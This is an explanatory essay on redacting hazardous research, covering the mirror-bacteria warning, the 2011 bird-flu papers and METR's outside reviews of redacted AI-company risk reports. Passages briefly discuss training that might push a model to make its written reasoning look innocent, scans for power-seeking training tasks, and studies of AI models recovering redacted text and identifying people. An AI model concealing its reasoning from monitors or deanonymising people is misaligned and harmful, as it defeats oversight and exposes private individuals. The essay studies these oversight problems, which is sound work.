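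*Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, is a warning published in *Science*. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. A manuscript headed "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation" describes how they wrote the paper. Jaspreet Pannu, a Stanford researcher, wrote the first draft, she and five others revised it, and all the authors then contributed to later drafts. Nineteen of them also helped write a separate 299-page technical report. Many of the people consulted became authors, so the consultation went further than an ordinary private review.

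They also warned governments before they published. Relman briefed officials at the White House and the National Security Agency. Glass told Ornes that, to avoid surprising anybody, the group had briefed the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments and had reached the Chinese government indirectly. They published on 12 December 2024, 34 months after the dinner.

The group decided to publish a detailed argument rather than a bare warning, and the technical report covers how feasible mirror bacteria are as well as the harm they might do. The group acknowledged that this drew attention to a destructive possibility, which is not always the best way to reduce a threat, but gave two reasons for doing it here. First, if nobody raised concerns, well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria eventually, and might give them dangerous traits for innocent reasons. Second,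 nobody could yet build them without many skilled people and a large budget, so disclosure would give malicious readers little they could use soon, while warning the scientists and funders whose help those readers would need.

The expected-value test supports this decision. The amount publication added to an attacker's chance of success, *u*, was small for the time being, since Drew Endy, one of the authors, put the cost of attempting a mirror cell at about $500 million. The benefit, *G*, was potentially very large, because the people most likely to cause the catastrophe did not want to cause it and would listen. For a method that one malicious person could use next week, *u* would be larger and *G* smaller.

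Zimmer and Ornes describe how the group tested its argument, but neither mentions the authors removing any passage for safety. The general idea was already public, since chemists at Purdue University had briefly raised the danger in the 1990s and *Wired* magazine had described it in 2010. Confidentiality could not have kept the idea secret, but it gave the group time to check the argument and prepare governments. The authors also had to agree on their wording, and one of them said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that the phrase they settled on, "unprecedented risk", may be too weak.

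The warning had visible effects. Kate Adamala, who had shared a grant to explore mirror life after the 2019 meeting, and her colleagues gave up their work on mirror cells. UNESCO recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making such cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders said they would not fund research leading to them. Two of the warning's authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research to create mirror bacteria had stopped. The long consultation may have made the warning more persuasive, but it also left less time to act on it.

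Some scientists remain unconvinced. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that creating mirror organisms is far beyond present science. He and others think a broad moratorium on early research is premature. Other critics point out that some sugars already exist in both forms and that the immune system can recognise both. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, ranked the threat at about number 382 on his list of possible harms to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue.

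The article's 38 signatures are not independent judgments. The signatories had discussed the evidence together, several had received money from Open Philanthropy, and people who doubted the danger were presumably less likely to sign. Even so, the signatories' agreement is more convincing than the enthusiasm of 2019, because they came from many more fields and some had to abandon a project they had hoped to pursue.

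### Review for harm in AI research

A consultation this long suits a rare warning better than the steady flow of AI papers. The Partnership on AI looked for practices the whole field could use and published a white paper with six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

It included conferences and journals because a cautious team can suffer if others follow different rules. In one scenario it invented, a team decides that releasing its training data would be irresponsible, and a conference rejects the paper because it requires authors to publish all their data. In another, an organisation delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor launches a similar system in the meantime. A talented young researcher might also choose an employer that has no review process, because publishing everything will help her career.

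AI researchers also have more trouble than computer security researchers deciding whom to consult. Security researchers can notify whoever maintains the flawed software, but a realistic fake video exploits human vision, so there is no equivalent person to notify. The Partnership on AI considered notifying people who work on detecting such videos. But anyone can claim to do that work, and whoever checked the claims would be accused of gatekeeping.

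In 2020, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, asked authors to submit statements about the effects of their work, and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advisers had reviewed them. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) describes this process and reports a survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Of the respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat).

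The wording of the question makes this support hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues described the review as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethical implications of publication. A respondent could favour such discussions without wanting reviewers to be able to block papers. The question also covered ethics in general, so respondents may have been thinking about privacy or bias rather than methods of attack.

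The surveyed researchers seem to prefer partial release. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Most would therefore object to MIRI withholding whole results, but many might accept OpenAI describing GPT-2 while withholding the full version. Zhang and colleagues ran the survey in September and October 2019, between OpenAI's third and fourth releases of GPT-2, when the dispute over the model was recent.

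Only 524 of the 3,030 researchers contacted, or 17%, completed any of the survey. Review had majority support among everyone contacted only if at least about 48% of the non-respondents favoured it. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had somewhat less influential publication records. The survey took place three years before ChatGPT appeared, and opinions may have changed considerably since.

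### Deferring to a few senior people

Private review is little use to writers who don't know any reviewers, or who get a verdict without the reasons. A researcher in effective altruism's biosecurity community, whose work Open Philanthropy funded, complained about both problems. The researcher argued that newcomers have to defer to a few senior people whose reasoning they can't see. In the researcher's account, Open Philanthropy's staff effectively controlled who could bring people into the field, were more cautious than many other experts, and had little time to explain their views. They also might not be able to explain why an idea was too dangerous to discuss without revealing dangerous information.

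Another biosecurity researcher described the effect on junior colleagues, who kept to a small "gospel" of approved projects such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Under the voting model, deference also weakens review, because five reviewers who all take their opinion from the same senior colleague provide only as much protection as one reviewer.

Outsiders have even less information. A sceptic who was writing about whether people exaggerate biological risks asked senior effective altruists for details of the threats that worried them. The sceptic reports that they refused because the details were hazardous, and that they also refused to take their concerns to a government health agency or the CIA for independent evaluation. Keeping the details from the public is easy to defend, but a qualified agency could have assessed the threats without publishing anything. The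 agency would then hold the information, though, and one of RAND's advisers had warned about sharing such information with governments.

Several people replied to the complaint. One, a grant-maker at another organisation, thought information hazards were only one cause of the field's secrecy. Writing things up also takes time, and organisations worry about their public image and their relationships with donors. The grant-maker considered these obstacles easier to overcome, and thought people could safely be more open about many topics, such as how to strengthen the norm against biological weapons.

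Others argued that policy work rarely depends on the secret details. The risk of natural pandemics already justifies stockpiling basic protective equipment, and the risk of laboratory accidents justifies much more. Newcomers therefore have to trust their seniors on far fewer decisions. This argument doesn't help someone choosing between a career in biosecurity and one in AI safety, because that choice may depend on how likely the worst attacks are.

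A third reply defended the caution. The commenter had heard that many governments started biological weapons programmes because they learned that other governments thought such weapons were powerful. If so, an open discussion meant to educate newcomers could cause great harm even without technical instructions.

Two experienced practitioners had already written guidance on information hazards for reading groups and people entering the field. One of them acknowledged that some colleagues would find it too cautious, that others would find it not cautious enough, and that others would prefer formal rules to personal advice. The researcher who made the complaint welcomed the guidance but thought it should also cover situations such as blog posts, shared documents and conversations with chatbots. The researcher also suggested a secure forum and a hotline where newcomers could text a trusted person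 to ask whether something was safe to discuss.

A hotline would offer quick private review and be much easier for a newcomer to use than a panel. But if one person answered every question, that person's mistakes would spread through the whole field. Several people from different institutions could instead take turns answering and publish their reasons without the hazardous details. Newcomers could then learn to judge simple cases themselves, and the senior people would have more time for the hard ones.

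The warning about mirror bacteria later gave newcomers one severe threat they could study in detail. A commenter on the announcement welcomed this because biosecurity had often relied on experts who could not explain their fears in public. Another replied that public examples already existed, such as disputed experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Newcomers can't use these examples to judge the threats that remain secret, but reading 299 pages of argument and the criticisms of it is better training than learning a list of approved projects.

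## Removing passages from a published text

If reviewers object to one passage in an otherwise useful draft, the authors can remove it and publish the rest. In the invented report, cutting the paragraph that explains the method would keep it from attackers while still giving governments the argument and the recommendations. Whether this works depends on how much a reader can infer from the remaining text and whether defenders who need the missing passage can get it.

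### Five ways to cut one paragraph

A paragraph might contain the name of a tool an attacker would need, instructions for using it, and an estimate that four people could do the work in seven weeks for $90,000.

| Method | What the published report contains | What a reader still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing, because the text closes up | The general danger, but perhaps not that a passage is missing |
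| Black out | A black bar as long as the paragraph | Where the secret is, how long it is, and that the authors thought it worth hiding |
| Generalise | "A small team could do this with tools that are easy to get." | That the method is cheap and needs nothing rare |
| Give ranges | "Two to ten people, less than six months, $10,000 to $1 million" | The rough scale of the effort |
| Move to an annex | A note saying that qualified readers can apply for the full text | That the full text exists and who holds it |

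Deletion draws the least attention, but honest readers may think the authors only guessed that an attack was possible, unless they add a note on the first page that a passage is missing. Generalising may still help an attacker, who can learn from the vague sentence in the table not to waste time on rare equipment.

Ranges hide only the figures, so the authors would still have to deal with the tool and the steps. If they always add and subtract half of the true value, a cost of $90,000 becomes "$45,000 to $135,000", and anyone who guesses the rule can recover the original figure by taking the midpoint. They can avoid this by using fixed bands chosen before anyone knows the figure.

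Of the five options, only an annex keeps the full text available to defenders. Partnership on AI lists a similar "ask for access" policy among its release options, because it lets others check and build on the work while making misuse less likely. Somebody must also decide who qualifies for access.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team in the Netherlands had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it but did not pass between humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

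US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that people could misuse, to review both drafts. In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to publish the redacted papers in March 2012 and give certain authorised researchers the full details. The board had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the board's request unprecedented in science.

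By then Fouchier had announced his result. Redaction could hide the method, but anyone interested in such a virus already knew that a laboratory could make one.

Getting the details to the right people was the harder part of the plan. The research might help scientists watch bird populations for dangerous changes in the virus, and those scientists might need the passages that the board wanted to cut. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair said that the board did not intend to keep information from people with a legitimate need to know. But Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

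In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts, which gave more detail on how easily the viruses spread. By the end of March the board had changed its mind. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

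The board's members had agreed that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, but Berns thought the failure of the redaction plan also influenced them. These two influences are hard to separate. Once the annex proved unworkable, the board had to choose between publishing everything and suppressing important findings, so its members had a reason to hope the papers were safe.

Even a working annex would have been hard to protect if many laboratories needed it, since any of them could have leaked the methods. A secure system could reduce that risk by recording who opened which file. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommended setting up such systems, with different levels of access and a record of use. It also recommended that publishers, funders and security agencies help write criteria for redaction. A journal that received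 a similar paper now might therefore face much the same problem as in 2011.

### The botulinum sequence

In 2013 two papers reported a botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known. Scientists already recognised seven types, A to G, so the discoverers called theirs type H. At their request, the journal let them publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database.

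Later tests removed much of the reason for secrecy by showing that the toxin could be treated. According to the review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, existing antitoxins neutralised it, although less efficiently than they neutralise the familiar types, and researchers renamed it. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* also reports that a combination of existing research antitoxins neutralised it. The withheld sequence was still that of a very dangerous toxin.

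The discoverers could not have known this when they asked to withhold the sequence, and their caution was reasonable on the evidence they had. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* nevertheless argues that withholding it may have increased the overall risk. One possible reason is that it is harder for laboratories to develop a defence against something they can't examine. It is also harder for them to find out that the danger is smaller than the discoverers thought, so a redaction can delay the evidence that would justify lifting it.

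This is a good reason to decide in advance when to review a redaction. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee complete and sign a form for each restriction. The form covers who could misuse the material and how much harm they might do, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk, and a date or condition for reconsidering wider release. For the toxin, the condition could have been the first independent test of existing antitoxins. The proposal also requires a named external reviewer for the more important claims, because without a procedure an exception for infohazards could be used to hide whatever is inconvenient.

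### The toxic molecules

In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about an AI system they normally used to look for new medicines. As an exercise, they had used it to look for poisons. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. They did not make any of the molecules, so the predictions for the new ones were untested.

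In the commentary, Urbina and his colleagues disclosed the general idea, how little time the work took and how many molecules it produced, but withheld the structures of the new molecules and other specifics. This is nearly the reverse of the bird-flu plan, under which readers would have learned what the scientists had made but not how.

Hiding the molecules keeps them from people who lack the software or the skill to generate them again. It does little against a capable chemist, who could generate a new list from the general idea. Urbina and his colleagues acknowledged this, writing that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to create them again. They judged that a warning to their field was worth that risk. Anyone who obtained such a list would still have to make the substances, which is difficult.

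### Judging a redaction when nothing happens

No attack seems to have resulted from any of these publications. That is weak evidence about whether the authors and journals decided correctly, because such attacks are rare whatever anyone publishes. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that publishing the bird-flu papers in full created a 5% chance of misuse by now, and a 50% probability that it created no chance. After years without misuse, she should still think the first possibility is about 49% likely.

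The absence of an attack using the botulinum toxin is just as hard to interpret. Withholding the sequence may have stopped somebody, nobody may have wanted it, or somebody may have wanted it but lacked the ability to use it. A would-be attacker who gives up for lack of a detail is unlikely to tell anyone.

The cases are better evidence about the drawbacks of redaction and the reasons for it. The botulinum case shows that the reason for a redaction can weaken once other scientists do more tests. The bird-flu case shows that a redaction plan can fail because nobody is ready to run the annex. Researchers can also measure how well a redaction conceals details, without waiting for an attack, by asking someone who hasn't seen the original to recover what is missing from the redacted text.

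### Text that stays in the file

Some redactions fail because the words are still in the document. A PDF stores the letters on a page separately from any shapes drawn over them. If a black rectangle covers the paragraph in the invented report, a reader may be able to select the text underneath and copy it. In its redaction guide, the US National Security Agency therefore advises removing the underlying text before producing the PDF, according to *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022). *Story Beyond the Eye* also shows that removing the text is not always enough, because the positions of the remaining letters can reveal how wide the hidden words were. Replacing the passage with a standard label, such as "paragraph removed", before laying out the page avoids both problems.

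The files used to produce a paper can also contain deleted material. arXiv, the most widely used repository for papers not yet peer reviewed, publishes authors' source files alongside the finished text. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) examined all 2.7 million submissions with such files and found hidden material in 88% of them. Much of it is probably harmless, since the count includes unused files and routine data about how a file was made. But some submissions contained passwords, discussions between co-authors or links to internal documents. Papers connected with leading security conferences had significantly more hidden material than others. Uploading a cleaned version does not remove the material from public view, because anyone can still download the earlier version.

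A newer problem is that an AI system asked to cut a passage may remove it and then mention it while explaining the change. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tested six models on 100 writing tasks in which a user asked for an item and later withdrew it. About half of the replies mentioned the edit, and a reader who saw only the reply could recover the withdrawn item from about 13% of them.

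Most of these remarks came before or after the document, so a user who copied only the document would have avoided them. But an automatic check found one inside the document in 5% of cases when the model worked in a conversation and 14% when it worked as an agent with files. Among replies that mentioned the edit, deleting the sentence that did so cut the number of recovered items from 303 to 24. Rereading the final text of the invented report and deleting any such remarks could therefore remove most of this risk.

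### Clues elsewhere in the document

Even if a paragraph is completely removed, the rest of the report may reveal what it said. If the report puts the cost of the whole attack at $400,000 and gives $250,000 and $60,000 for two of its three stages, readers can subtract to find that the blacked-out third figure is $90,000. Recommendations can also reveal removed details. If the report urges governments to license sales of a particular tool, readers will guess that the missing paragraph named that tool.

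*Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) suggests judging a redaction by how many plausible texts could fill the gap, and how varied they are. Suppose the hidden word is the name of one of 1,000 tools. Only one name in 20 fits the black bar, which leaves 50. The next sentence says the tool is free, as are one in five of these, leaving 10. A footnote shows that it existed before 2015, which leaves five. A reader now has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, although no single clue gave away much. The calculation assumes the clues are unrelated. If free tools tend to have names of that length, more candidates would remain.

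If an attacker can easily test all five candidates, the redaction delays them only by the time needed for five tests.

Other publications can also let readers work out what was removed. In one scenario from Partnership on AI, an organisation reviews its research thoroughly and publishes only the parts it considers safe, but misjudges which parts are safe. A student uses them to reconstruct the rest and makes it public. Redacting the invented report would have a similar weakness if the tool's manual explained the missing steps. The redaction would then mainly avoid drawing attention to the manual.

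### Recovery by AI models

AI models make it quicker to search for and combine such clues. Most tests so far have used names and private facts, because researchers can hide these safely and know the right answers.

Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, collected 514 essays and emails and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from them. Eleven AI models redacted the texts under written secrecy policies, and another model judged which facts a reader could still infer. The models redacted either by masking sensitive words and phrases or by rewriting the text, once or twice, without the sensitive content. The results below are for GPT-5-mini, which removed the largest share of sensitive facts.

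| Redaction method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words | 41.8% | 75.8% |
| One rewrite | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% |

After masking, a reader could still infer more than half of the sensitive facts. Two rewrites removed most of those facts, but also most of the useful content. Blacking out a whole paragraph should hide more than masking words in it. But if the method described there also affects the report's summary, costs and recommendations, the authors must still choose between leaving clues in those parts and losing the argument.

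How much redacted text a model can recover depends heavily on what else it can read. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, had a small model restore masked names, places, dates and other details in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It restored about 15% exactly with general sources, such as summaries and legal reports, and up to 57% when its sources included the original judgments. A version of the model that reasoned before answering did much better than the ordinary version with the originals, but hardly better with general sources. This suggests that authors should worry at least as much about what else is in print as about how capable the model is.

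Models with web search can look for those other sources themselves. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews around real people who had described themselves publicly online, removed the direct identifiers and asked AI models who each person was. The best systems named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then masked the names of places, organisations and the like in a sample of interviews that the models could identify, and at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of them. The risk to an average text is lower, because that figure counts a success by any of several models and excludes interviews that none of them had identified. Among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released in anonymised form, Wen and Li verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They had no list of correct answers for those interviews, so there may have been matches they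 could not confirm.

Some results are more reassuring. In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning*, Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that an AI model recovered fewer than 10% of the words their redaction tool had removed. However, they work for the company that built the tool, and they used an older model as the attacker. They also counted only exact matches, so a paraphrase of a dangerous step would score zero even though it could be just as useful to an attacker. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a study that found a low risk of AI models identifying people in well-anonymised Swiss court rulings but warned that the risk could grow.

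A search can usually find web pages about a real person whose name has been removed, but a new method of attack may not appear anywhere else. Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether AI models can infer a missing idea, in *Reconstruction*. They gave seven models the reference lists of 643 scientific papers, with the titles and abstracts of the cited works but nothing from the papers themselves. Each model made five guesses at what each paper had proposed, and other models judged whether the guesses matched.

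The best single model averaged 13.3% correct guesses across six fields. When four models reviewed one another's guesses and chose the best five, the average rose to 36.0%. The average was still 31.1% for papers that became public after the models' training data ended, so memory of the papers is unlikely to explain most of the success. However, the AI judges disagreed considerably about the chosen guesses. A match also meant getting the main idea right rather than the working details, so the result is more worrying for someone hiding an idea, such as a faster way to train AI systems, than for someone hiding laboratory instructions.

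Most of the guesses were also wrong, and an attacker would not know which ones to trust. When models guess names, their confidence is often a useful guide. For six of the systems that Wen and Li tested, 89% to 97% of the answers marked as high-confidence were correct. Chen and colleagues report no such measure for ideas. An attacker who had to test each guess in a laboratory could spend months on the wrong ones.

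Before publishing the invented report, its authors should remove references that only the missing paragraph needed, because these can reveal a good deal about it. They could also ask an AI model to fill in the paragraph and have someone who knows the original compare the two. A successful guess would create a new copy of the dangerous text, so they should run the test on a computer they control. A failed guess would show only that this model could not recover the paragraph, and readers will still have the report when better models appear.

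## Redacted risk reports from AI companies and who checks them

Some AI companies publish risk reports arguing that their own models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and they also black out passages in these reports. Removing a method of attack from the invented report can leave its argument intact, but a company that removes details of how it trained a model may be removing the evidence for the conclusion it wants readers to accept.

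One remedy is to let an outsider read the full report and publish an attestation, a statement about what the company removed and whether it matters. The company shows the outsider both versions of the report under a nondisclosure agreement and answers questions. It then publishes the redacted version, and the outsider publishes the attestation separately, so readers get an informed opinion on the passages they can't see.

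Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the redactions hide something that would overturn the report's conclusion, and an 80% chance that an outside reviewer would find and disclose it if it were there. If the reviewer discloses nothing like that, the reader's estimate should fall to about 2%. An attestation is therefore stronger evidence when the reviewer can see more and is freer to write about it.

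### Four tests for a redaction

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early trial of this arrangement. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In August 2025 it gave a small team at METR a draft that showed the proposed cuts and replacement text, and asked the team to judge the cuts publicly on four criteria. In early 2026 METR applied the same criteria to Anthropic's report on the newer Claude Opus 4.6.

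| Test | Question | Pilot report, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | Small cuts about training data, training methods, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification | Does the outsider agree with the company's public reasons? | Yes | Broadly, but METR would have reworded the public safety label |
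| Balance | Do the cuts fairly balance the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic could have published part of one passage |
| Materiality | Do the cuts bear on the outsider's disagreements with the report? | Cuts that compared models were material to METR's assessment | The cuts had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Under the first test, METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut in the pilot report where it occurred. Only someone with both the redacted and unredacted versions can confirm this, and without that confirmation, readers could not be sure that the unmarked pages were complete.

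The pilot report shows that a redaction can be justified and still remove important evidence. Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was similar to Opus 4. It redacted the evidence for this. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figures but asked it to summarise what they were about.

Anthropic then added a note to the public version saying it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" used to train Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The estimate and the details about Opus 4.1 were the only redactions METR considered material. Readers of the summary know what kind of evidence exists but not how large the increase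 was. METR relied on what it had read in private when it agreed that the report's conclusion also covered Opus 4.1.

The attestation is also limited because METR could not directly verify Anthropic's compute estimates. It received some information about how Anthropic had calculated them, and later a check of whether the model's final score on a programming test fitted the trend from early in training. METR could therefore tell readers that the hidden figures supported the argument, but not that the figures were correct.

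### How few of the cuts concern danger

Anthropic said it made the cuts in the pilot report to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the cuts fell into these categories and said the missing details would plausibly help Anthropic's competitors. Most of the subjects METR listed, such as training methods and differences between model generations, are ones any company would hide from a rival, whether or not they were dangerous.

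The Opus 4.6 report labelled four of its five redactions as intellectual property and only one as public safety. METR accepted the four as appropriate, including the one for a passage that was only commercially sensitive. It wanted the fifth label to mention operational security, which concerns the company's own defences, so that redaction partly protected the company as well as the public.

These proportions don't show that the other four passages were harmless to publish, because a trade secret can also be dangerous and a label that gives one reason can leave out another. METR's proposed label for the safety cut named two reasons, and companies could do the same wherever two apply. Readers would then know whether a company had considered danger when it removed a passage.

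The third test also differs from the expected-value test for a dangerous paragraph because it counts costs to the company. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages in full would impose costs on Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. If publication would hurt only the company, it can reasonably keep a passage private, but this is a weaker reason than preventing an attack and should be overridden sooner when the passage is material.

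### Evidence outside the report

The four tests apply only to text that the company wrote into the report and then removed, not to anything it left out from the start. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. It received much of this in private correspondence and did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece in the report.

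Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those. METR mentioned this in its own review and lowered the severity of one of its objections, partly because of that check. Even the unredacted version of Anthropic's report did not include the 4% figure.

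In the pilot, METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This exchange seems to have improved the public report more than the inspection of the redactions did.

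METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers in its internal chat and let METR contact other staff privately, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person. That employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's answers. METR published the questions, but the answers are still private.

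Companies can also mislead readers with a summary without redacting anything. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 surveyed staff believed the model could soon become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR compared this with the model's system card, a public document that describes a model and its test results. According to the card, five of the 16 had originally said such a replacement was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but could not tell how much.

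In another report from February 2026, Anthropic discussed the risk that its models would automate research. METR found that the company had counted one missing survey response as negative. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. The statement "METR agrees with Anthropic" could therefore refer to the conclusion, the argument or the redactions, since METR can accept one and reject another.

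Exchanges between the reviewer and the company before publication make it harder to see what the company first wrote. An earlier version of the pilot review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, a few of them new. METR attributes much of the change to Anthropic's revisions. In 2026 METR published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one for each version it received, with a list of the issues it had dropped. This gives the company credit for fixing mistakes while keeping them on record. METR did the same for the report on automated research and recommended that readers use the original review.

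### Who can change the outsider's review

An outside evaluator's own report may also be redacted. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reviewed the report before METR published it. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later wrote in a forum comment that the published version omitted details and specific wording of a checklist like the one Anthropic completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August.

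According to Sato, none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and the review was reasonable for a report that METR did not present as formal oversight. None of the three items sounds dangerous to the public. The reasoning extracts might have helped other researchers check whether METR had interpreted the model's reasoning correctly. The comment described the kinds of material that were missing without revealing any of it, and the report could have done the same.

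In November 2025, METR published a report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The report opened with a notice that METR had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. A lawyer can check a report for trade secrets, but the need for a communications team to review it is less obvious, since that team's job is to protect the company's reputation.

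Anthropic had similar powers. It reviewed the pilot attestation before publication and, according to METR, changed nothing. For the Opus 4.6 review, it had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. METR did reword one minor objection, which was that the training of Opus 4.6 might differ too much from its predecessor's for Anthropic to rely on the earlier model's good behaviour. The new wording revealed less about those differences. METR disclosed the change and wrote that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

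Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This term limits the harm a veto can do. Suppose an outsider carries out 100 reviews and finds a serious problem in 10, and the companies veto publication of those 10. If the public knows about every review, the ten missing ones will look suspicious. If it learns of a review only on publication, it sees 90 favourable reviews and doesn't know that the other ten took place.

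### A report that no company could veto

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) under different terms in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report about the industry, which none of the four companies had a right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

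The companies still had considerable control over the evidence. Each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. According to METR, a company could also leave the project for any reason, without any announcement, until it approved information for the report.

Letting companies leave silently can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose 20% of companies have a serious problem, and half of those leave, along with 5% of the others. Only about 12% of the remaining companies would have a serious problem, and readers can't correct for this if they don't know that anyone left. The four named companies all stayed, and nothing suggests that a fifth dropped out, but under these terms an outsider would not find out if one had.

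METR said it marked a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it called subjective. A number of interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a mark. METR also admitted that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

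Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is good practice, and METR stood by its conclusions. The high bar is more concerning. If it meant METR would disclose a conclusion-changing redaction only 40% of the time, instead of the 80% in the earlier example, a clean attestation would lower the reader's suspicion only from 10% to about 6%. Nobody outside METR knows the true figure. The unmarked cuts also mean that readers of the Frontier Risk Report can't assume a passage without a mark is complete, whereas readers of Anthropic's pilot report can.

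METR does not take payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (credit for running models), according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Such credits can be valuable; $600,000 worth were stolen from one METR researcher's server. One commenter on the Frontier Risk Report thought METR needed its relationship with the companies more than the companies needed the evaluation.

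METR can evaluate a model without the developer's cooperation only if the model is already public. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists, METR produced 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. To examine a model that a company uses only internally, an evaluator needs the company's permission, and the company can set conditions.

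METR did not have the same freedom in its next report as it had in May. Its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) again needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. They had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information.

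But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR defended the arrangement as a way to try out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the friction of a formal relationship. An informal understanding may work well when the findings are mild, as they were here. The understanding would matter most after a finding that could delay a product, which seems not to have happened yet in any of these reviews.

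### When most of the evidence is missing

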